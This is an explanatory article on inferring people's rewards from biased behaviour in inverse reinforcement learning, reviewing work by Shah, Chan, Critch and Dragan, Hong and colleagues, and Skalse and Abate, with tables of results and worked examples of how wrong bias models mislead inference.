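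There were six kinds of expert. One planned optimally and one planned only a few steps ahead. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naive and the other sophisticated. An overconfident expert overestimated the chance of a step's most likely outcome, and so took risky shortcuts. An underconfident expert underestimated that chance. Each kind also had a noisy version that chose actions by the noisy rationality formula, making twelve in all.

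For each kind of expert, the analyst received 8,000 demonstrations. Each was a complete policy, which gave the expert's action on every square of a grid, so it contained far more information than a single path through the grid. The known-rewards method used 7,000 of the demonstrations to learn the planner and inferred rewards for the other 1,000. The optimal-start method had to infer rewards for all 8,000, using an additional 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal expert.

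Shah and colleagues scored each method by finding the best policy for the rewards it inferred, then measuring how much true reward that policy collected as a percentage of the maximum possible. They repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds.

For comparison, they also inferred rewards without learning the expert's biases. They trained the same kind of network to copy either optimal or noisily rational experts, then used it to interpret all twelve kinds of expert. This separates the effect of learning the planner from the effect of using a network.

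The table gives average scores from the paper's appendix. In the last row, an exact planning calculation that assumes an optimal expert replaces the network.

| Method | Six experts without noise | Six noisy experts | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, known-rewards method | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
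| Network, optimal-start method | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network, learning both without the optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both ways of learning the planner did better on average than assuming the expert was either optimal or noisily rational. Their main benefit was that they worked reasonably well for both noisy and precise experts. Assuming optimality worked badly for noisy experts, and assuming noisy rationality worked less well for precise ones.

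Shah told Filan that he was surprised by the small advantage of knowing some of the rewards. That advantage comes entirely from the two noisy experts with hyperbolic discounting, for whom the known-rewards method scored almost 99 per cent and the optimal-start method about 76 per cent. For the other ten experts, the optimal-start method scored slightly higher, at 88.4 per cent against 87.7.

According to Shah, these scores depended mostly on whether the method found the square with the highest reward. Complete policies make that square easier to find, because they show where even a short-sighted expert would go from a square right next to it. A method could therefore score well while getting most of the other rewards wrong.

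### Does approximation cost more than learning gains?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) also describes the benefit as very limited.

The main evidence for this conclusion comes from experts who plan optimally. For them, the exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the known-rewards method scored 86.9 per cent. The paper's text reports 86.2 per cent for the optimal-start method, but the appendix lists that score for a variant that adjusts the planner and the rewards in turn, and 88.5 per cent for the version that adjusts both at once. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

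However, an optimal expert has no bias to learn, so this comparison can show only the loss from using a network, not the benefit of learning. For the other experts, replacing the exact planner with a network lowers the average score from 71.9 to 67.0 per cent if the analyst assumes optimality in both cases. Learning the planner from known rewards then raises it to 89.5 per cent. By this measure, the gain from learning is more than four times the loss from approximation.

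Almost all of that gain comes from the noisy experts. For the six experts without noise, using the network lowers the score by 9 points and learning the planner adds nothing on average. The exact planner scored 96.1 per cent for the naive expert and 96.7 per cent for the sophisticated one, even though it models both as optimal. It scored only 8.7 per cent for an expert with noise but no other flaw. An analyst who assumes optimality must treat every random slip as deliberate, much like one who sets β far too high.

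Most analysts would assume noisy rationality instead, but the appendix contains no result for an exact planner that makes that assumption. The network version scored 79.7 per cent, and an exact planner would have to score more than 10 points higher to beat the known-rewards method. That is plausible, because exact planning added 9 points for the experts without noise when the analyst assumed optimality. So the paper's conclusion may well be right, but the experiments don't establish it.

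Part of the loss may also come from this network, which performed ten rounds of value iteration. On a 14 × 14 grid, a corner can be 14 steps from the centre even without walls. Tamar and colleagues used 20 rounds on 16 × 16 maps. Shah recalled in the interview that the network probably had too few rounds to reproduce optimal planning exactly, and that it could only approximate the experts' biases.

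### Accurate predictions from worthless rewards

Learning the planner and the rewards together gave almost worthless rewards when the planner was not initialised to be optimal. The score was the same for all twelve experts, which suggests that the best policy under the inferred rewards depended little on the expert's behaviour. Shah noted that positive and negative rewards were about equally common on the grids, so optimising randomly guessed rewards would also have scored about zero.

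Yet this version best predicted what the experts would do. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards where they were, and checked how often each method predicted the expert's next action. The table shows the results for an optimal expert.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Reward obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Network, assuming optimality | 61.3% | 87.3% |
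| Network, known-rewards method | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Network, optimal-start method | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Network, learning both without the optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The version without the optimal start predicted actions best for all twelve experts but inferred the least accurate rewards. The exact planner predicted actions worst for all twelve. An analyst studying real people can measure how well a method predicts their actions but cannot check the inferred rewards against the true ones, so they could choose the best predictor without knowing that its rewards were the least accurate.

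The network and the inferred rewards can both be wrong and still predict behavior correctly together. Suppose the program assigns a reward of 10 to the tea shop and 4 to the bookshop, while the network learns to predict that Nora walks towards the smaller reward. Together they correctly predict that she goes to the bookshop. But an assistant that acts to maximize the inferred rewards will bring her tea. Moving the walls doesn't reveal the error, because the network still predicts that she walks towards the smaller reward.

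A less worrying explanation for the exact planner's poor predictions is that several actions are often equally good, which the researchers note makes high accuracy difficult. For example, two routes around a wall may be the same length. A network may learn which one the simulated expert tends to take, but an exact planner has no data on that tendency. Such errors lower prediction accuracy but are not evidence that the rewards are wrong.

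For a better test, the analyst could plan with the inferred rewards, using a method other than the network that produced them, and ask the person whether the result is what they wanted. The researchers' score worked similarly, but it relied on knowing the true rewards.

### Shah's later view

In the interview with Filan, Shah was no longer convinced that the paper would matter for making advanced AI safe. The original plan had been to learn a complete account of what people want and have a very capable system pursue it. Shah had come to prefer systems that stay uncertain about what people want and keep asking. If asked to design a city, such a system might read about earlier cities, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who asked. Using people's behaviour to infer what they want would be well under a fifth of the work.

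Shah had also come to view noisy rationality more favorably. It meets two requirements for a useful model of people: it gives every action a reasonable probability and makes better actions more likely. Shah still expected it to lead to misinterpretations of systematic mistakes. For practical purposes, Shah has recommended modeling specific biases or using extra information, such as the rankings that T-REX uses.

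### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues also start from examples of behaviour with known rewards, but they train a network to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour instead of learning a planner.

They reran the grid experiments with 5,000 policies for training and another 2,000 for choosing when to stop. Averaged over 30 trials, their method scored close to the maximum for every kind of expert and matched or beat the known-rewards method in every case. They suspect the earlier method lost accuracy because it had to approximate the expert with a network and then work backwards through that approximation. If so, the examples contained enough information about the biases.

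This approach can handle experts who do the opposite of what they want. In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to reach a goal, but the demonstrations showed it circling a point on the opposite side of the table. Ordinary imitation methods left the arm further from the goal than it started. The new method was trained on 1,280 other tasks with the same reversal and known rewards, so it had learned to infer that the goal was on the side opposite the demonstrated point. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal, it averaged 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a program trained on the true rewards.

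When behaviour is ambiguous, the network's output approaches the average of the possible rewards as the training data grow. Suppose the analyst knows what many other smokers want. Among those who smoke on nine days out of ten, 70 per cent value abstaining 1 unit more than smoking, and 30 per cent value it 1 unit less. The network will estimate that the next such smoker values abstaining 0.4 units more than smoking. This is a sensible estimate for someone drawn at random from the group, but it describes the group rather than the individual. It also requires someone to have found out what the other smokers want.

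Small errors in the inferred rewards can have large effects, because a program that maximises those rewards may find and exploit the errors. In a harder task, where the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, it averaged 0.02 with only 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states for each. A variant that predicted the best action instead of the reward averaged 0.70 with the same amount of data. But that variant needs someone to label the best actions, and its policy becomes useless if the dynamics change.

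### Deeper planning networks

Other researchers have improved value iteration networks themselves. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) adds shortcuts between distant layers, which makes it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) uses even deeper networks to solve 100 × 100 mazes, which typically take thousands of planning steps.

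Networks like these could remove the limit of ten rounds. But both papers are about finding good routes, not copying biased experts and inferring their rewards. A deeper network would also not prevent worthless rewards, because a more flexible planner has more ways to fit the behaviour with the wrong rewards.

### Learned planners and real people

All the experts described so far were simulated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used records of people playing two traffic games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a highway.

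The researchers assumed that people look further ahead in some situations than in others. They trained several policies on the same reward function, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps h and using a learned estimate for everything after that. Another network then learned how much weight to give each policy in each situation:

P(a|s) = Σ P(h|s) × Pₕ(a|s)

The reward function came from adversarial IRL, which trains a network to distinguish real moves from simulated ones while training the simulated player to make moves that the network classifies as real. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's in games excluded from the training data.

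| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial IRL with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight clearly improved the predictions but changed the inferred rewards much less. The rewards inferred by the two IRL methods correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better in the crossing game and about equally well in the overtaking game. The standard model of planning may have distorted the inferred rewards only a little, or both methods may share the same error. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because the players' true rewards are unknown.

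The inferred rewards at least did not just mirror people's behaviour. In the crossing game, the researchers divided situations into ten types by position on the road and distance to the nearest car. The rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although people waited more often in six. This makes sense if people want to get across and wait only because a car is coming.

The evidence that the method measures real foresight is weaker. People whose inferred foresight varied more between situations reported less anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.3 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for game scores. In the overtaking game, the estimated change in foresight near another car was also inconsistent between training runs.

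*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) presents a simpler way to learn a person's habits. Ordinary noisy rationality treats mistakes as independent, so if someone has taken the same wrong turning five times, the predicted chance of a sixth is unchanged. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies. Each mistake makes policies that include it more likely, which raises the predicted chance that the person will repeat it. The method adapts to a person within a single episode, and it predicts people's behaviour as well as imitation learning does while using far less data. It is meant for predicting and cooperating with people, not for working out what they want.

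### Language models as models of people

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so they might need fewer examples. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a player's moves in a grid world and had it write short programs that could explain them, such as "patrol the grid clockwise". Their system, ROTE, then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, as other methods weigh candidate reward functions.

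The action a program predicts gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε equally. If ε is 0.1 and there are six actions, the expert's action is 45 times as likely under a program that predicts it as under one that doesn't.

Ten people acted out ten short scripts, and another 25 tried to predict their next moves. ROTE predicted the moves about as accurately as the human judges and better than the other methods tested, including imitation learning. The judges were better at anticipating patrols and goals such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The task suited ROTE because the players were following simple instructions.

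ROTE's programs describe what someone does without mentioning what they want. Like the indifferent planner, they ignore rewards, which is one reason they can be so short. The program "smoke, then phone your sister" would predict the smoker's evenings very well, but an assistant could not use it to decide whether to supply the cigarettes. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their method predicts only actions, not beliefs or goals.

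*Centaur*, a language model fine-tuned on over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, covers far more kinds of behaviour. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) reports that it can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. In principle, an analyst could use such a model as the planner and vary the rewards in the description until its predictions matched a person's choices. But a description contains only the payoffs the experimenter offered, and the participants may have cared about something else.

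Without such training, a language model may bring back the assumption that people are rational, which the analyst wanted to avoid. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large set of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people made. But when the models were asked to infer things from other people's choices, their answers closely matched those that people gave. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their behaviour, so the models may share this error.

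## Comparing a correct, an approximate and a missing bias model

Shah and colleagues could not isolate how much a bias model helps, because the network that learned the biases also made planning errors. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan avoid this problem by simulating experts whose biases follow exact formulas. The analyst is given the right formula, a slightly wrong one, or only the usual assumption that the expert is noisily rational.

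### Biases as changes to one equation

Value iteration repeats one calculation, the *Bellman update*:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) × [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum averages over possible next states. Chan and colleagues create biased experts by changing one part of the update at a time.

| Part of the update | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Noisy choice | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
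| Probabilities | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem even likelier |
| Probabilities | Optimism | Good outcomes seem likelier |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Gains and losses grow only logarithmically, and losses count c times as much |
| Sum | Extremal bias | The best moment counts instead of the total |
| Discount | Myopia | A lower γ, a limit of h steps, or a hyperbolic formula |

Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. For the illusion of control, the expert replaces each probability with

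P(s′|s,a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″|s,a)ⁿ

where the sum runs over the possible next states. On an icy street where a step succeeds nine times in ten, an expert with n = 2 expects it to succeed 99 per cent of the time. With n = 0.5, the expert is underconfident and expects only 75 per cent.

An optimist multiplies each probability by exp(ω[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With ω = 3.16, the optimist thinks a fair coin toss for a prize worth 1 has a 96 per cent chance of paying out. A negative ω produces a pessimist.

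For the extremal bias, the expert replaces R + γV with

max(R, (1 − α)R + αV)

At α = 1 this is the larger of R and V, so the expert prefers a single step worth 4 to ten steps worth 3 each.

The hyperbolic formula is (R + V)/(1 + kV), which gives 1/(1 + kd) for a reward of 1 at delay d. But it does not reproduce Alice's change of mind on the way to the cafe. Each step of delay adds k to the reciprocal of a reward's value, whatever the reward's size. Two rewards therefore keep the same order as both come closer, and the expert never abandons a plan. The comparison covers steep discounting but not the time inconsistency that Evans and colleagues modelled.

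### The test problems

The main tests used 20 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of two states, with random probabilities. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The analyst watched the expert for 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

Chan and colleagues scored the analyst by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the analyst finally assigns to the true reward function. The score is 0 if the analyst is certain of the true function, and ln 64 ≈ 4.16 if the analyst learns nothing and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely. A score above 4.16 is worse than the analyst would have got without watching the expert.

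They repeated the tests on a slippery 5 × 5 grid, where falling into a hole carried a penalty of 10 and two prizes were each worth between 0 and 4. They also used a simulated driving task.

### When ignoring the behaviour is better

When the expert was biased and the analyst assumed noisy rationality with β = 10, inference became much worse in both the random problems and the driving task. This mistake harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did when the analyst modelled them correctly. In some cases the result was worse than the analyst's prior.

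With a horizon of two steps, for example, Nora turns left whatever the bookshop on her street is worth. If the bookshop is equally likely to be worth 10 or 5, an analyst who knows her horizon learns nothing about its value from her left turns, so the log loss stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

An analyst who assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 takes every left turn as evidence that the bookshop is worth 5, and becomes nearly certain of that value whether the true value is 5 or 10. Averaged over these two cases, the log loss rises from 1.17 after one left turn to 3.18 after three, so more data makes the result worse.

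The high β in these experiments probably made the effect larger. Fitting β might have reduced the damage for some biases, as it did when Ghosal and colleagues tested several of the same formulas.

Log loss also penalises rare, confident errors heavily. Suppose an analyst gives the truth a probability of 99 per cent in nine cases out of ten, but only one in 10²⁰ in the tenth. The average log loss is 4.6, which is worse than the prior's 4.16, even though the analyst's best guess is usually right. A score worse than the prior's therefore shows that the analyst's confidence is dangerous, but the best guess may still usually be right.

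### How biased behaviour can reveal more

If the analyst knows the bias exactly, a biased expert can be more useful than a perfect one. In the random problems, every bias except the prospect bias had at least one strength at which the analyst, given enough behaviour, learned more from the biased expert than from the perfect one. With 30 steps, the most informative expert was the optimist with ω = 3.16. Next came an expert with n = 0.1, who thinks all possible outcomes are almost equally likely, and then a noisily rational expert with β = 10. The results on the grid were similar.

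These were the best strengths for each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. Chan and colleagues report that the differences are highly significant, but the test used about 800,000 simulated results, so even a tiny difference would have been significant.

To explain the finding, they use *mutual information*:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R|π)

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. H(R) is the analyst's initial uncertainty about the reward function, and H(R|π) is the uncertainty that remains after the analyst has seen the expert's complete policy. Regardless of how good the policies are, the mutual information is zero if every candidate reward function leads to the same policy, and no uncertainty remains if each leads to a different one.

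Suppose an expert chooses between A and B, where B is worth 0 and A is equally likely to be worth 1, 2, 3 or 4. A perfect expert always picks A, so the analyst never learns its value. A noisily rational expert with β = 1 picks A 73, 88, 95 or 98 per cent of the time, respectively. If this expert picks B 12 times out of 100, the probability that A is worth 2 rises from 25 to 98 per cent. Chan and colleagues use the same kind of choice to prove that, for any number of candidate reward functions, a noisy expert can reveal everything about the reward function when a perfect one reveals nothing.

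However, learning from noise takes a lot of data. If the expert picks A once, the probability that A is worth 4 rises only from 25 to 28 per cent. Large values are even harder to tell apart. If A is worth 10, the expert picks B about 45 times in a million, and if A is worth 11, the expert picks B about 17 times in a million.

Skalse and colleagues point out that such inferences depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. Real datasets of people's preferences between AI responses usually contain only one comparison per pair, according to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025).

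Some evidence suggests that people's mistakes carry this kind of information. *Time will tell* (2018) describes a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee on risky choices. People did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but they chose it more often when the difference in utility was larger. The experimenters estimated the utilities from choice frequencies, so this was not an independent check.

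### Short-sighted drivers

Systematic biases can reveal rewards even when the expert doesn't act randomly. In one part of the grid, a perfect expert steps away from a hole regardless of which prize is larger. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger prize, so the analyst can tell which prize is larger.

In the more realistic driving task, a driver wants to merge into a lane with two slower cars while staying close to a target speed. The analyst knows the driver's reward function except for the weight on speed, which has four possible values. The driver plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. The last column of the table converts each log loss into a typical probability for the true weight.

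| Planning horizon | Log loss | Probability of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

With no evidence, the log loss would be ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so the analyst learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. That driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed.

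Counting the weights that lead to overtaking reproduces these scores. If two of the four weights do, the analyst narrows the possibilities to two, which gives a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If only one does, the analyst identifies it exactly but cannot tell the other three apart, so the average log loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.824.

Chan and colleagues also tried a method that returns a single best estimate of the reward function. Its estimates scored 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for horizons of three, five and seven, where 1 means that the estimated weights are exactly proportional to the true ones. The poor estimate at a horizon of seven did limited harm to planning, which scored 0.856 on a scale where the best possible route scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. The search for the best estimate started from the true weights, which a real analyst would not know.

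The extra information matters more when the situation changes. Suppose the expert who chose between A and B must now choose between a sure reward of 1.25 and a 50 per cent chance of getting A. The gamble is better if A is worth 3 or 4 and worse if it is worth 1 or 2. An assistant that had watched only a perfect expert would have to guess which option is better, because that expert's earlier choices would have been the same in all four cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how well inferred rewards carry over to new environments, and for the same reason its guarantees exclude experts whose choices have no randomness.

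### Approximately right models

An analyst will rarely know a real person's bias exactly, so Chan and colleagues also tested approximate models. When the model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, inference was often still much better than under noisy rationality. They also tested models with the wrong form of myopia, using a low discount factor for an expert with a short planning horizon, and vice versa. Both mismatched models still worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

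The same is true of Nora. Suppose the analyst thinks she is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.6, when she actually plans only two steps ahead. This analyst expects her to turn left fairly often even if the bookshop is worth 10. Their average log loss is 0.71 after one left turn and 0.87 after three, compared with 3.18 after three for the analyst who models no bias.

A model with the right type of bias can still mislead the analyst if the planning horizon is wrong. If the analyst assumes Nora plans three steps ahead instead of two, her modeled plans reach the bookshop, and the inference is exactly as bad as with no bias model. A horizon of one step is also wrong but does no harm, because the analyst then learns nothing from her left turns and keeps the prior.

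In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found a similar pattern for experts who are still learning. Their simulated expert explored a 5 × 5 grid and updated its estimates of each action's value after every attempt. There were 25 candidate reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 attempts, an analyst who assumed a fixed, noisily rational policy had raised that probability only slightly.

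Analysts who knew that the expert was learning did better than those who did not, even if they were wrong about how it learned. The parameter λ controlled how much the expert relied on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its current estimates of later states. When the true λ was 0.5, analysts who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 assigned the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent.

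Learners can also reveal more about their tastes than fully informed experts. Suppose two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. A learner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

An approximate model of an expert's bias may work better than assuming noisy rationality, but may not make a biased expert more informative than a perfect one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from an expert's bias requires a precise model of it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) later proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model.

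### From simulated experts to real people

Chan and colleagues used simulated experts because they could not check inferences against a real person's true rewards. The simulations made the analyst's job easier than it would be in practice, because the list of candidate reward functions always included the true one and each expert had a single bias from a known set. Real people may have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

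Correctly modelling only one of several biases can be worse than modelling none. Suppose an expert thinks that a fair coin toss has a 75 per cent chance of paying out, and multiplies tomorrow's rewards by 0.6. This expert values a coin toss for a prize of 10 tomorrow at 0.75 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.5. An analyst who assumes that the expert uses the correct odds and an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 happens to infer the right prize, because 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 is also 4.5. An analyst who uses the expert's actual discount factor but still assumes the correct odds infers a prize of 15, because 0.5 × 0.6 × 15 is 4.5.

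These results do not yet amount to a practical method. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites them as evidence that modelling people's irrationality improves inference, but its own method adjusts only β.

Chan and colleagues also suggest applying their finding by training people to act in a biased way, such as short-sightedly, while demonstrating a task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea with people who compared short stretches of a vehicle's route. The researchers trained some of them to judge each stretch by the reward collected within it, and others by how far the decisions fell short of the best ones.

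The training brought people's answers close to the rule they had learned. But when people had to apply the rules in a new setting, their answers no longer followed one of the rules. The researchers think this may be due to fatigue. Someone trained to be short-sighted on one task might also stop being short-sighted on the next, and the analyst would then be using the wrong bias model.

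## How far a wrong model can mislead, and how to check one

Eva can take a prize worth 1 to her now or wait two steps for one worth 3. Her discount factor is 0.5 per step, so the later prize is worth only 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to her today, and she takes the 1. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes from this choice that the later prize is worth less than 1/0.81 ≈ 1.23. Suppose Eva later owns that prize and someone offers to swap it for one worth 1.5. An assistant that relied on the analyst's estimate would accept, and Eva would lose half the prize's value.

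With the right discount factor, the analyst would have concluded only that the later prize is worth less than 4. The wrong one makes this limit 3.24 times too low. With a wait of ten steps, the limit would be about 357 times too low. Small errors in the discount factor also compound over long waits. If Eva's discount factor were 0.89 and the analyst assumed 0.9, the limit for a prize 100 steps away would be three times too low.

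No model of a real person is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives nearly right rewards. Hong and colleagues are optimistic that it does, while Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the rewards.

### An almost perfect model with a badly wrong answer

Hong and colleagues describe the reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and infer the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under a model of the expert. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the expert's real action probabilities and the model's, and the error in the rewards by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

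One proof shows that in tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel, a slightly wrong model of the expert can cause a large error in the inferred reward parameters, θ. For any assumed planner, any record of behaviour and any margin of error above zero, there is a possible expert who stays within that margin of the planner in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

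In a simplified version of their example, an expert sets a dial between 0 and 1, preferring low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if θ is near 1. The analyst assumes the expert is noisily rational, which is correct with one exception. When θ is almost 0, the expert is a billion times more likely than the formula predicts to choose a setting in a tiny interval at the top of the dial. If that interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the expert lands in it about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence between the true and assumed models is only about 0.01. But if the analyst sees only one choice and it falls in that interval, they infer that θ is near 1.

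Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. It requires the expert's quirk to match the recorded actions exactly, while almost identical actions remain unlikely. Most records of this expert's behaviour would also mainly contain low settings, which would lead the analyst to the right answer.

### When a small model error guarantees a small reward error

Their main result is a bound on the average squared error:

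E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × KL

The KL divergence here is averaged over the states the expert visits, with θ at its true value. The number c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*. For every action in every state, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing how well the analyst's model fits at the true θ and at the inferred θ. No model can predict the expert's actions better than the expert's own probabilities do, and at the true θ the analyst's model does worse than them by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred θ can therefore fit better than the true θ by at most the KL divergence. Strong log-concavity implies that the fit gets worse by at least (c/2) × distance² as θ moves away from its best-fitting value, which is the inferred θ. So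 (c/2) × distance² between the inferred and true θ is at most the KL divergence, which gives the bound.

Suppose θ is how much more a person values abstaining than smoking, and the analyst knows that it lies between −3 and 3. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, c is about 0.045, and a person with θ = 1 would smoke on 27 per cent of days. If they actually smoke on 30 per cent, the KL divergence is 0.0024. The bound then guarantees that the inferred θ is within 0.33 of the true value, and the actual error is 0.15.

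For a person with the same θ who smokes on 90 per cent of days, the KL divergence is 0.89. The bound then allows an error of 6.3, more than the whole range of θ, so it guarantees nothing. The actual error is 3.2, enough to reverse the sign. The bound also weakens quickly when preferences may be strong. If θ could lie between −10 and 10, c would fall to about 0.00005, and the bound would be useless even for the person who smokes on 30 per cent of days.

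The analyst cannot calculate the KL divergence in the bound from the record alone, because it depends on the true θ. At the inferred θ, the model fits the 90 per cent smoker perfectly.

Hong and colleagues explain strong log-concavity by saying that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch. They also give a simple case that breaks the condition. On a small grid, going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger, and it is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. An expert who goes up could have a θ of 2 or 8, so the analyst's fit has two peaks even though the expert is behaving normally.

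They also work out how a wrong discount factor affects the KL divergence. If the expert's discount factor is γ\* and the analyst assumes γ, then

KL ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ\*))

For Eva, who has two actions and rewards of up to 3, this gives 96, which is far too large to be informative. To bring it down to 0.01, the analyst would have to know her discount factor to within about 0.0002. The formula does show that the error shrinks to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one. Hong and colleagues prove a similar result for false beliefs about the dynamics.

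### Tests on grids, a lander and ten people

Since these bounds are loose, Hong and colleagues also ran experiments to measure the errors caused by more natural biases. In the first set, simulated experts moved around three 8 × 4 grids. They could stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a reward of 3. They moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The analyst knew everything except the reward for reaching the goal, which could take 64 values between 1 and 4.

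Some experts underestimated how often they would slip, so they took the dangerous route to the goal even when the waypoint was much closer. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The analyst assumed that all of them were noisily rational, with accurate beliefs and the right discount factor. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the KL divergence. In one grid, the error rose especially fast as the experts' beliefs about slipping got worse, but so did the KL divergence. How much a false belief changed behaviour therefore predicted the reward error better than how false the belief was.

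The second set used a version of Lunar Lander in which the analyst had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the landing pad was in, given 10,000 observations at a time. Some simulated pilots were wrong about how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished training. Again, smaller model errors were associated with smaller reward errors.

Finally, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to underestimate gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true expert. The analyst's model followed this program some of the time and a nearly optimal pilot the rest of the time. The error in the inferred position fell as the program's share of the model rose.

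This test uses mistakes that nobody designed, but it makes improving the model unusually easy. As the human-like share of the mixture rises, the model gets steadily closer to the right answer, and it reaches it at 100 per cent. A psychologist who improves a model of one bias but leaves out another might not make such steady progress. The experiments also had only one unknown number each, so they are weak evidence about problems in which every state might have its own reward.

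### Comparing reward functions by what they recommend

Skalse and Abate object to measuring reward errors by numerical distance. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.01 more than smoking under one reward function and 0.01 less under another. The two differ by only 0.02, but abstaining is the better choice under the first and smoking is better under the second. If abstaining is instead worth 1 more under one function and 100 more under the other, they differ by 99, but abstaining is the better choice under both.

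A better distance would be small exactly when it is safe to optimise one reward function in place of the other. Skalse and Abate use a measure called STARC, which ignores changes that never affect how a reward function ranks policies. These changes are potential shaping, reshuffling reward among an action's possible outcomes, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. STARC first replaces each reward function with the version of smallest overall size reachable by shaping and reshuffling, then scales both versions to length 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the scaled versions.

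The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. A reward function that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from every reward function that does not. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

Skalse and Abate then call an assumed planner f robust to an expert who really uses planner g if it meets three conditions. First, for every reward function R\* the expert might have, any inferred reward function R with f(R) = g(R\*) must be within a distance ε of R\*. Second, f must be able to reproduce anything the real expert does. Third, when the expert does use f, the inferred reward function must also be within ε of the true one.

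### Which errors each planner tolerates

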